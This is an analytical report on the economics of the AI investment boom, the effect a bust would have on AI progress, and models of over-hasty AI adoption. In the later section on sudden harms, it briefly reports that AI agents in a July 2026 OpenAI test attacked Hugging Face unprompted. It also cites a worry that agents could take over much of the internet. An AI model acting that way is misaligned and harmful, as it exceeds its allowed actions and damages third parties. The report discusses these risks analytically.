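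Li avoids having to decide what counts as AI by looking at all investment in equipment and intellectual property, which includes software and research. This investment peaked at 11.5% of GDP in 2000 and was only slightly lower in early 2026, after rising about 0.8 percentage points since 2024. The share has climbed about as fast as it did in the 1990s, but from a much higher starting point. A high share does not prove excess, since it was already high before the AI boom. The recent rise suggests that AI spending has mostly added to other investment rather than replacing it.

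The largest forecast is Van Nieuwerburgh's, in which the United States invests $10.3 trillion in AI infrastructure from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of GDP a year. The paper estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion and forecasts 183 gigawatts of capacity by 2032. That capacity would cost about $7.5 trillion, and the rest of the investment would go towards campuses that open later. On this forecast, the AI build-out would be larger relative to the economy than the American booms in canals, railroads, electrification, highways and telecommunications. Tiarsmith (2026), in *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes*, gives a figure of 2.24% for the railroads.

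However, this compares actual railroad spending with a forecast in which AI companies keep building for eight years. If spending followed Wachter and Wachter's figures of 1.2%, 2.4% and 3.4% of GDP for 2025–27, then halved and stayed there, the eight-year average would be about 1.9%, less than the share spent on railroads. The forecast has also changed a lot. Columbia Business School, where Van Nieuwerburgh teaches, earlier reported it as 2.8%, and Tiarsmith gives 3.22%. Even 3.63% would be less than the 4.6% of GDP that Britain spent on railways from 1845 to 1850.

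### Does revenue cover the cost?

A boom can be very large without being excessive if customers pay enough for what it builds. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue covers 143% of the yearly cost of data centres in service.

The difficulty with any such ratio is working out the yearly cost, because companies buy chips and buildings once and then use them for years. Accountants spread the price over the years the asset should last, a charge called depreciation. At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, a one-gigawatt campus needs about $28 billion of chips and other IT equipment, $11 billion of buildings and $2 billion of power equipment. Suppose that the buildings and power equipment last 20 years, electricity and other running costs come to $1 billion a year, and customers pay $9 billion a year. The result then depends on how long the IT equipment lasts:

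| Life of IT equipment | Yearly cost | Revenue as share of cost | Same, with an 8% return included in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | $6.3 billion | 142% | 113% |
| 4 years | $8.7 billion | 104% | 87% |
| 3 years | $11.0 billion | 82% | 71% |

The last column adds a return of 8% a year on half the purchase price, roughly the average amount investors have tied up in the campus. With the four-year life that Wachter and Wachter assume for servers and AI chips, a campus that looked very profitable with six-year equipment barely covers its costs and does not earn its investors 8%. The 143% is good evidence that AI data centres have paying customers, but weaker evidence that investors will earn a normal return.

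It also matters where the customers get their money. Suppose an AI lab earns $60 million from its users, raises $40 million from investors and spends all $100 million renting a data centre. The data centre's owner has $100 million of revenue, but 40% of it will disappear if the investors stop funding the lab before its own sales can cover the rent.

Costs will keep rising for years even if spending levels off. If each year's capital expenditure by the five hyperscalers is spread over five years, depreciation would be about $333 billion in 2026, less than half of what they are spending. It would reach $520 billion in 2027 and, even if spending then stopped growing, $708 billion in 2028. These figures are somewhat too high because buildings last longer than five years. To keep up with these costs, revenue would have to grow by the 64% a year that Warren and Gildea estimate, reaching about 2.7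 times its current level in two years.

Some AI businesses were growing much faster than that in 2026. Google's cloud revenue rose 103% from a year earlier to $30.7 billion in the third quarter, and its cloud operating profit roughly tripled to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). The AI company Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.1 billion a year earlier.

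Growth of 64% looks achievable for a year, even though the two largest cloud businesses are growing more slowly overall. Tunguz, a technology investor, puts growth at 37% for Amazon and 43% for Microsoft, but those figures include a lot of ordinary computing. If AI made up 40% of a cloud company's revenue and the rest grew by 10%, total growth of 37% would mean that AI revenue had grown by 78%. Growth of 64% will be harder to repeat in the second year, when the companies will be starting from a much larger total.

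### Shortages now, perhaps a glut later

In late 2026, the industry was short of compute, the processing capacity for training and running AI models. *What to Do About the Coming Glut of AI Data Centers* (MacCarthy, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that demand for data-centre capacity will reach 56 gigawatts in 2027, while companies will add only 51 gigawatts of new capacity. For 2028, the bank forecasts demand of 86 gigawatts and new supply of 68. Memory chips are scarce, and their prices have soared. Local opposition is also slowing construction. Texas and New York have halted new AI data centres, and developers cancelled $260 billion of data-centre projects in 2026.

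MacCarthy still expects a glut, on the view that the shortage is temporary and AI is following the same course as the railways and the internet. The forecast MacCarthy cites shows the shortage lasting until at least 2028. However, the shortage would disappear if demand in 2028 were 21% lower than forecast, and forecasts of British railway revenue in the 1840s were wrong by more than that.

A shortage at the time of ordering is also poor evidence that the new capacity will find customers when it opens. Shipowners who ordered during shortages tended to earn low returns. American utilities had no glut of capacity when they ordered too many power stations in the early 1970s. AI data centres take less time to build than nuclear reactors, which should make errors smaller, but the companies building them are planning for much faster growth than the utilities did.

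Some of the apparent demand for power does not exist, because developers sometimes ask several utilities to supply the same data centre and each utility counts the request. New rules for applicants have begun to remove these "phantom" data centres from the waiting lists. Customers can inflate demand for any scarce product in a similar way, since those who expect to receive half of what they order have a reason to order twice as much.

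Usage figures can also mislead. AI companies measure usage in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Google processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024 and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026, about 330 times as many. That is a doubling roughly every 87 days, faster than the hundred-day doubling that misled fibre investors. This time the growth is real, but token counts are a poor guide to revenue, as passenger numbers were for the British railways. A model that reasons at length before answering may use many times more tokens than an older one, and customers won't necessarily pay many times more for the answer.

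### Who is paying for it

The hyperscalers began the boom with large profits from advertising, software and online shopping, so they could pay for data centres without borrowing much, but they have started to borrow more. Aldasoro and colleagues report that AI companies raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. They also owed about $200 billion to private credit funds, which lend to companies but are not banks.

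Income from existing businesses still pays for most of the AI build-out. Even in the third quarter of 2026, Alphabet's operating cash flow covered about 83% of its capital expenditure. American railroads before 1873 relied mostly on bonds and had little income until the trains were running. If its data centres disappointed, a hyperscaler could keep paying its lenders out of advertising revenue for a long time.

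Companies that build data centres and lease them to hyperscalers are in a weaker position. Van Nieuwerburgh explains that a hyperscaler's promise to pay rent lets the owner borrow heavily, while the hyperscaler's reported debt stays low. BIS adds that some of these leases contain exit clauses. If a developer borrowed $8 billion for 15 years to build a campus and the tenant left after five, the developer would still owe most of the money, and its chips might be out of date. Outsiders find such risks hard to measure because companies disclose little about the terms. BIS also warns that borrowers may have pledged the same asset to more than one lender.

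Bivens, an economist at the Economic Policy Institute, considers this financing less fragile than that of the American housing bubble before 2008. That seems right for the boom as a whole, but lenders who financed a single campus with a single tenant are still vulnerable.

Circular financing has also become common. BIS finds that it makes up a sizeable share of the AI industry's financing and expected revenue. In the fibre boom, equipment makers such as Lucent similarly lent money to the carriers that bought from them.

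Anthropic is an example of how closely these companies now depend on each other. MacCarthy reports that it expects to spend at least $518 billion over the next decade with six partners, including Google, Amazon and Microsoft. That averages about $52 billion a year, but its revenue in the first half of 2026 was running at about $33 billion a year. Anthropic can afford this spending if its revenue keeps growing at anything like its recent pace. If it doesn't, the cloud companies would lose one of their biggest customers.

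Alphabet would also lose as a shareholder. *Alphabet发布2026年第三季度财报* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), says that Alphabet gained $99 billion in the second quarter from its stakes in companies such as Anthropic and SpaceX. In the third quarter, it lost $8.7 billion on such stakes. Its net profit fell 24% from a year earlier, although its operating profit rose 30%.

### The autumn fall in share prices

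AI companies made up 40% of the value of the American stock market in 2025, up from 24% in 2022, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. Investors were paying for a lot of future growth. In May 2026, the large companies in the S&P 500 index were paying yearly dividends of 1.06% of their share price. Wachter and Wachter use the simple share formula from earlier to calculate that investors who want a return of about 8% after inflation must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year in the long run.

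Growth of 7% a year would be far faster than the American economy has ever sustained. But the calculation leaves out share buybacks, which also return money to shareholders. If buybacks were as large as dividends, the growth rate investors need would fall to about 6%. Even 6% is very optimistic unless AI speeds up the whole economy.

Share prices fell in the autumn. Alphabet's shares dropped 10% to $291 after its third-quarter results in late October, 29% below their highest price of the past year. The Next Web reported that on November 5 the Nasdaq was about 12% below its October record. 24/7 Wall St. reported that the PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

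These falls are large, but smaller than the 40% that Greenwood and his colleagues count as a crash. Alphabet's shares would have to drop to $245 to reach that threshold, and to about $172 to match the median fall in Gildea's busts. American Bell's shares recovered from a larger fall in the 1880s. The autumn fall is therefore weak evidence of whether a bust has begun, but it makes raising money by selling shares more expensive for companies.

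### Is investment too high or too low?

BIS compares AI with the canal boom of the 1830s, the British railway boom of the 1840s, electrification in the late 1920s and the internet boom of the late 1990s. In each case, it says, a real breakthrough attracted more money than commercial returns could justify, and the reversal caused a recession. BIS sees AI investment as similar in scale and speed. But like Ahamed's examples, these four cases are weak evidence of how likely a bust is. BIS's stronger argument is its contest model, which gives a reason to expect overinvestment even if AI works well.

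Some economic models support the opposite conclusion. In 2025 Epoch AI released GATE, a model that links investment in compute to the share of human work that AI can do, and calculates the level of investment that would make people best off. With its standard settings, that level is many times what companies were spending at the time, because the world pays tens of trillions of dollars a year in wages. If AI could eventually do work worth $5 trillion a year, getting there one year earlier would be worth about $5 trillion.

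GATE's result depends on its assumption that more compute will reliably automate more work. In its standard version, investors also know this in advance, which removes the main risk real investors face. GATE also calculates what would be best for society, but companies might capture only a small part of the benefit, as with research. AI investment could therefore be too low for society and still too high for investors.

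Wachter and Wachter's paper might look like further support for higher investment, but it does not argue that companies should invest more. It assumes that they are investing sensibly and asks what they must believe. In the model, the amount of capital worth owning rises in proportion to productivity. The five companies' capital before the boom comes to $620 billion, and they are set to invest $2,452 billion over 2024–27. If a quarter of the capital wears out each year, the increase in AI productivity that would justify this is

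(2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7.

Companies are therefore acting as if AI had become about 2.7 times as productive. Wachter and Wachter say the companies may be wrong, because of a bubble or because each hopes to win customers from the others.

Used in reverse, the formula gives the share of planned spending that would be excess if the assumed productivity gain were too high. If AI had become only twice as productive, it would justify about $1,705 billion of investment, and 30% of the planned spending would be excess. If it had become 1.5 times as productive, more than half would be excess. The model is therefore more useful for estimating the size of a possible overshoot than for ruling one out.

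Wachter and Wachter also show how a bust could happen even if companies have been right so far. They suppose that AI has a 50% chance of making another jump of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030, which leaves a 25% chance that neither jump comes. Companies would then eventually need to spend only $441 billion a year to replace worn-out equipment, 60% less than estimated spending in 2027. These probabilities are assumptions, not forecasts, but the logic is sound. Much of the spending in a construction boom goes on expansion, so investment can collapse once companies have as much capacity as they need.

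### Which signs of past busts are present

Warren and Gildea list two traits that AI shares with past busts: investors can buy shares in companies that focus entirely on AI, and outside money, much of it debt, is helping to pay for construction. They consider revenue and demand the main differences. The other evidence fills out the comparison:

| Sign of past busts | AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Heavy spending relative to the economy | Present |
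| Shares in specialised companies | Present |
| Outside money and debt | Present, but existing businesses still pay for much of the construction |
| Several companies building for the same customers | Present |
| Suppliers financing their customers | Present |
| Inflated figures for demand | Partly present, in duplicate requests for power |
| Revenue too low to cover yearly costs | Absent by Warren and Gildea's estimate, which depends on how long chips last |
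| Idle capacity | Absent; Morgan Stanley forecasts shortages through 2028 |
| Share prices down by 40% or more | Absent for the chip index and Alphabet, despite large falls |

Most of the missing signs appear late in a boom, so their absence is less reassuring than it looks. Fibre-optic cable could lie unused only after companies had laid it, and revenue per mile on British railways fell only as the new lines opened. By then, investors had already committed their money. Warren and Gildea's growth rate should give an earlier warning. If AI revenue grew by only 30% in 2027 while companies kept receiving the chips they had ordered, costs would start to overtake revenue well before many data centres stood empty. Companies could still cancel undelivered chip orders, much as American utilities cancelled reactors.

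## What an investment bust would do to AI progress

A bust would sharply cut spending on new chips and data centres, but AI could keep improving using the chips, researchers and ideas that companies already had. Internet traffic similarly kept doubling every year while the fibre companies went bankrupt. How much AI progress would slow depends on how quickly the existing chips would wear out, who would still pay to run them, and how much progress relies on adding chips every year.

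### The two AI winters

Funding for AI research collapsed in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s, periods now known as AI winters.

AI funding first collapsed when governments lost patience. By 1966 American agencies had spent about $20 million on machine translation, and an official review found it slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation. In 1969 Congress told the Defense Department to pay only for research with a direct military purpose. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to Britain's Science Research Council that methods that worked on toy problems would fail on real ones, because the number of possibilities to search grows explosively as problems get larger. Britain then cut its support until only a few universities, including Edinburgh, still did much AI research. In the mid-1970s the American defence agency DARPA cancelled a grant of $3 million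 a year for speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon University.

Companies played a larger part in the second collapse. In the 1980s they bought expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists, and often ran them on expensive computers built for the programming language Lisp. By 1987 cheaper general-purpose computers could do the same job, and the Lisp-machine industry, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed. Expert systems were also costly to keep up to date. DARPA cut its AI spending around the same time, and by the end of 1993 more than 300 AI companies had closed or been bought.

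Useful research continued through both AI winters. In the 1970s, Stanford researchers built MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics and became a model for later expert systems. In 1989, two years after the market for Lisp machines collapsed, Yann LeCun and colleagues at Bell Labs trained a neural network to read handwritten postcodes. Today's AI models descend from this line of work.

A new bust might do less damage than the earlier ones. AI had few paying users in the 1970s, so the money disappeared when a few officials changed their minds. More than a billion people use AI in 2026, and many of them, or their employers, pay for it. The earlier collapses also followed disappointing results, whereas investors could now lose money by building too much, even while the technology was improving quickly. On the other hand, AI research used to be cheap enough for a professor with a few students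 and an ordinary computer to carry on through an AI winter, but nobody can train a leading model that way today.

### How long the chips would last

Fibre-optic cable lasts for decades, but AI chips need replacing after a few years. If chips last five years, a fleet with equal numbers of every age loses a fifth of its capacity each year once buying stops.

The real AI fleet is much younger, because companies have bought more every year. Suppose the capacity they buy has doubled each year. More than half of the fleet is then less than a year old, and only 3% is in its last year. Starting from a capacity of 100, the fleets would shrink or grow as follows:

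| Years after the bust | Evenly mixed fleet, no buying | Young fleet, no buying | Young fleet, purchases halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 97 | 123 |
| 2 | 60 | 90 | 142 |
| 3 | 40 | 77 | 155 |
| 4 | 20 | 52 | 155 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 129 |

If companies stopped buying chips, the young fleet would still have 77% of its capacity after three years, then lose the rest quickly. If they only halved their purchases, which would still be a severe bust for chip makers, capacity would grow from 100 to 155 over three years, compared with 800 if it had kept doubling.

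Chips can last longer than five years. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 Nvidia chips, faults in the chips or their memory caused roughly 200 interruptions in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 8% of its chips a year at that rate. Owners are more likely to retire chips because newer ones do more work with the same electricity than because the old ones fail. In 2025 Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. That year, Meta lengthened its assumption to five and a half years, and a Google executive said the company's seven- and eight-year-old AI chips were still fully in use.

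A bust would give owners less reason to replace old chips. When power is scarce, owners can gain by swapping an old chip for one that does more with the same electricity. After a bust, power would be easier to get, and money for new chips would be harder to raise. An Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2023, uses about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs 12 cents an hour. The chip rented for about $2 an hour in 2025. The rent could fall by 80% and still be more than three times the cost of the electricity.

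### Where the cuts would fall

A bust would first hit AI labs that rely on investors, probably within months. The lab in the earlier example earns $60 million from users, raises $40 million from investors and spends all of it on computing. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example in which a lab uses 64% of its computing for research to make its models more capable and 19% for serving customers. With those shares, our lab would spend $64 million on research. If investors withdrew, it would want to protect the computing that serves customers, because that brings in revenue. Taking the full $40 million from research would leave $24 million, a cut of about 62%, and customers would notice nothing at first. These shares are only an example, but a lab in this position would cut research much more than its services.

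Cheaper computing would have the opposite effect, also within months. If rents halved, the lab's $60 million would buy more computing than $100 million did before. Labs with long contracts at the old price would have to renegotiate, so newcomers and universities might benefit first.

Companies can also quickly reassign idle chips to other work. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted research on its Astra model for security reasons, and the computing allocated to one kind of training for models of that class fell by 59% in a week. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that increased work on other models offset about 85% of the decline.

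Researchers' jobs would change more slowly, perhaps over a year or two. Weak companies would lay off staff, many of whom would join richer companies or start new ones. Some work would stop, as it did in telecommunications after 2000. But AI labs increasingly use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, to do research. OpenAI reported that in mid-August, agents in its research organisation did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work. Agents run on chips, so a lab that cut its computing would also lose research labour.

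Political support would probably take years to change, and could go either way. In the 1970s governments paid for most AI research, so the bust came when they cut funding. Companies now pay for most of it, and governments matter more for deciding what companies may build than for funding research. People who lost savings or jobs in a crash might want tighter limits on the industry. But the US and Chinese governments would still fear falling behind each other, and either could buy idle computing capacity cheaply.

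### How fast AI was improving in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that a model can complete half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models reached up to 27 hours.

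The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

AI does less well in everyday research. According to the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents completed without help an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

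*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such company data with horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Models are particularly weak at judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

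Even so, AI already seems to be speeding up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders can't fully check METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

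### How much progress depends on more chips

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate how much progress would slow if compute grew more slowly. In their model, compute matters twice. Labs use it to train models, and they also use it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. With the estimates they use, and growth measured in logarithms,

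growth of time horizon = 0.454 × (growth of training compute + 0.95 × growth of experimental compute).

If both kinds of compute quadruple each year, the time horizon grows by a factor of 4^0.885 ≈ 3.4 a year, doubling about every 7 months. If they only double each year, it grows by a factor of about 1.85 a year, doubling about every 14 months.

Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projection, in which compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then slows. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. It would reach 80% seven years later than on the old trend. If extra compute also brings diminishing returns, a 50% success rate on week-long tasks would be delayed by seven years instead of two. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after compute growth slows.

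The delays would be shorter if AI kept improving at its late-2026 pace until the slowdown began. If the length of tasks models can complete started at 27 hours and doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach a month of work, or about 167 hours, in nine or ten months. At half that pace it would take about 19 months, so the delay would be less than a year.

The fast pace may not last even without a bust. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, found that horizons were growing tenfold a year. It forecast slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because by then reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) would already take up a sizeable share of spending on compute. The slowdown had not appeared by November, when horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year.

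Even if compute stopped growing, better algorithms would keep AI improving for a while. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year, so labs can get the same result a year later with less than a third of the compute. But in their model, this pace depends on running more experiments every year. If doubling the compute for experiments doubles the speed at which algorithms improve, their equations imply that with compute frozen, algorithms would improve 2.2-fold in the first year and 1.5-fold in the second. The time horizon would then grow by 44% in the first year and about 20% in the second, instead of more than tripling each year.

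Better algorithms could make up for worn-out chips at first. If a fifth of the chips wore out during the first year, the rest would still be able to do about 1.7 times as much work by the end of the year as the whole fleet could at the start.

These calculations assume that compute limits research and that extra labour, human or AI, cannot replace it. If AI agents can find better algorithms with few experiments, progress could speed up even with a fixed stock of chips. This looks more likely after METR's findings at Anthropic than it did in 2025. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But labs were adding compute quickly during this period, so the finding is weak evidence about what would happen if they stopped adding it. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks ease.

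The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, does account for AI speeding up AI research. Two of its estimates are for deliberate slowdowns, but losing compute in a bust could have similar effects. Larsen and Dean estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI improves itself faster and faster, by about a year. The lab in their example would have to cut its research compute by about three-quarters, somewhat more than the 62% it might cut if investors withdrew.

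A bust would slow AI progress much more if it stopped labs from running experiments than if it only postponed their next big model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that delaying one large training run by six weeks, with other research continuing, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

The timing of a bust could matter as much as its size. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace human AI researchers in 2027. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) adapts their model and notes that both versions take compute growth as given, which seems reasonable over two years "absent a market crash". In ronbodkin's main scenario, AI is slower to learn the kinds of judgement that are hard to test, and it doesn't surpass top experts at nearly all tasks until February 2029. A bust in late 2027 would come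 too late to prevent the advance that Lifland and colleagues forecast, because the chips would already be running, but it could considerably delay the one ronbodkin forecasts for 2029.

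## Whether AI will be used more widely or sooner than is good for society

Whether or not AI investors lose their money, people may use AI too widely or too soon. AI is used too widely when a use benefits the user or the seller but does more harm than good overall. Suppose a company saves $80 by letting an AI model handle a job, and the model's mistakes cost other people $90. Society loses $10, but the company has no reason to stop. If a year of testing would cut the damage to $10, the same use would be too early now but would benefit society after that year.

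### Why people might use too much

The simplest reason to expect AI to be overused is that some of the harm falls on people other than the user, such as a stranger whom a fraudster cheats with an AI model's help.

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and moved to Microsoft in 2024, adds a historical reason in *The Coming Wave* (2023). He argues that useful technologies almost always become cheaper and spread, whatever inventors and governments want, with nuclear weapons as a partial exception. This doesn't show that technologies spread too far, since electric light spread almost everywhere and few people wish it hadn't. The claim is also a little too strong, since societies have held back technologies such as human cloning. But when a technology harms outsiders, a strong tendency to spread makes the harm harder to limit.

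A race can even lead people to risk a disaster that would harm them too. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precautions makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which gives every team a payoff of 0. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each other team gets 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

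Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and its AI would now be more dangerous, which costs it ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

s = μ / (e × n),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. All of that risk is excess, because if every team chose full safety, each would have the same chance of winning and there would be no disaster.

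With μ set at 2, which makes differences in capability fairly important, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more rivals and more hostility raise the risk. More information does too, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has more to gain from skimping on safety. The percentages mean little, since the model's settings are arbitrary. The result on information is also a poor argument against letting inspectors into AI companies, because the model rules out binding agreements, and rivals who want to slow down together need some way to check on one another.

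Governments could stop such a race, but they tend to act slowly. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the floor of the US House of Representatives by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

### Three technologies that people cut back

Leaded petrol, ozone-destroying chemicals and nuclear warheads all grew for years after scientists had warned about them, and people later cut back all three.

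| Technology | Early warning | Peak | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | 1922–24 | About 250,000 tonnes of lead a year in the United States, early 1970s | Illegal for American road vehicles from 1996; last country stopped selling it in 2021 |
| Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) | 1974 | About 1 million tonnes a year, late 1980s | Down by about 99% |
| Nuclear warheads | 1945 | About 70,000, in 1986 | About 12,000 in 2026 |

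American refiners began adding lead to petrol in 1923 because it stopped engines from knocking. Public-health scientists had already objected, and in 1924 five workers at a New Jersey refinery died of lead poisoning. But in 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and the use of leaded petrol grew for nearly 50 years. It then fell partly by luck, because most new American cars from 1975 had catalytic converters to remove other pollutants, and lead ruins the converters. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters.

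Governments acted faster on CFCs, the main gases that scientists warned in 1974 could damage the ozone layer. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978, and world production dipped, but other uses grew and production reached a new peak in the late 1980s. It took an international treaty to bring production down for good. It helped that a few chemical companies made most of the supply and could develop substitutes, and that scientists could measure the gases in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions soon fell.

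Some of the scientists who built the atomic bomb warned of an arms race in June 1945, before the first bomb test. The United States and the Soviet Union then built far more warheads than they needed to deter each other. They could cut back after 1986 because they owned nearly all the warheads, could monitor each other with satellites and inspectors, and had become less hostile. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, which supports Suleyman's view that these weapons are a partial exception, though several of the nine are adding to their arsenals.

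Three successful corrections can't show how often societies correct their mistakes. Carbon dioxide emissions were still at a record high in 2025, decades after scientists first warned about them. In the three successful cases, it helped that people could measure the technology or its effects, that a small number of companies or governments controlled the supply, and that people could give the technology up without losing too much. The most advanced AI also has few suppliers, but once a company has released a model for anyone to download, it cannot get the copies back.

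Even CFC production was still growing more than ten years after the warning. That was tolerable because the damage built up slowly. A nuclear war would have left no time for correction, and the absence of one is weak evidence that 70,000 warheads were safe. If the risk of war had been 1% a year from 1949 to 1991, the chance of avoiding one for all 42 years would still have been 66%.

Some harms from AI could also be sudden. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being asked to, but did little economic damage. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, worries in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6–12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right about the timing, a correction as slow as the one for CFCs would come far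 too late. Slower harms, such as lost jobs or worse schooling, give governments more time to respond.

### When economists find excess

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) examines how fast an economy should adopt a productive technology that may turn out to be harmful. In the model, people become more confident that the technology is safe with each year that passes without a disaster, but some industries cannot switch back if one occurs.

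For example, suppose an industry produces $100 million a year with its old technology, growing by 2% a year, or $120 million with a new one, growing by 4%. Society discounts the future at 6%. There is a 20% chance that the new technology is dangerous. If it is, disaster has a 5% chance of happening each year. A disaster would do harm worth twice what the technology produces and, half the time, leave the industry unable to switch back. The chance of getting stuck in the first year is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.5%. Getting stuck would cost society $2.5 billion in lost output from the old technology and $6 billion in net harm from the new one. The expected loss is 0.5% of $8.5 billion, or $42.5 million, which is more than the $20 million gained by using the new technology that year. The industry should wait and, if no disaster comes, switch after about six years.

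A company that bore only half of the harm would switch immediately. Its share of the harm would just cancel out what the new technology produced, so its expected loss would be 0.5% of $2.5 billion, or $12.5 million a year. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption is too fast when companies bear only part of the harm. In their model, faster progress can also be a reason to wait longer, because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage. If the new technology grew by 5% a year instead of 4%, society's expected loss would rise to $72.5 million a year.

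Their case for waiting assumes that people learn about the danger at the same rate no matter how little they use the technology. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the risks. If people learn mainly through use, limited trials are better than a ban. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* that regulators decide whether a system needs a supervised trial before release, then use the results to approve or withdraw it. They find that taxing the expected harm works less well, because developers and regulators disagree about the risks and regulators can't see what developers believe.

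Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs faster growth against the risk of human extinction. Suppose AI raises consumption by a share g each year but has a probability δ of killing everyone. If v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, society should keep using AI as long as

δ × v ≤ g.

In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so v, the ratio of the two, is about 6. Even if AI raised consumption by 10% a year, using it would be excessive if the yearly risk were above 10%/6, or about 1.7%.

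As people get richer, v rises, so a risk that was once acceptable can become excessive. If AI carries a 1% risk of extinction each year, the best time to stop using it depends on the rate at which extra money loses its value to people. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, society should use AI for 40 years, raising consumption 55-fold and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under another common assumption, in which extra money loses its value faster, society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. Economists can't determine this rate precisely enough for governments to use the model to decide when to stop.

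Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, find excess without any disaster. When a company replaces a worker with AI, it keeps the whole saving, s. But the worker then has less to spend, so the industry loses sales of ℓ, and with N equal companies the one that automated bears only ℓ/N of the loss. If k measures how quickly further tasks become harder to automate, then

share of tasks each company automates = (s − ℓ/N) / k,

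share that would earn the companies the most together = (s − ℓ) / k.

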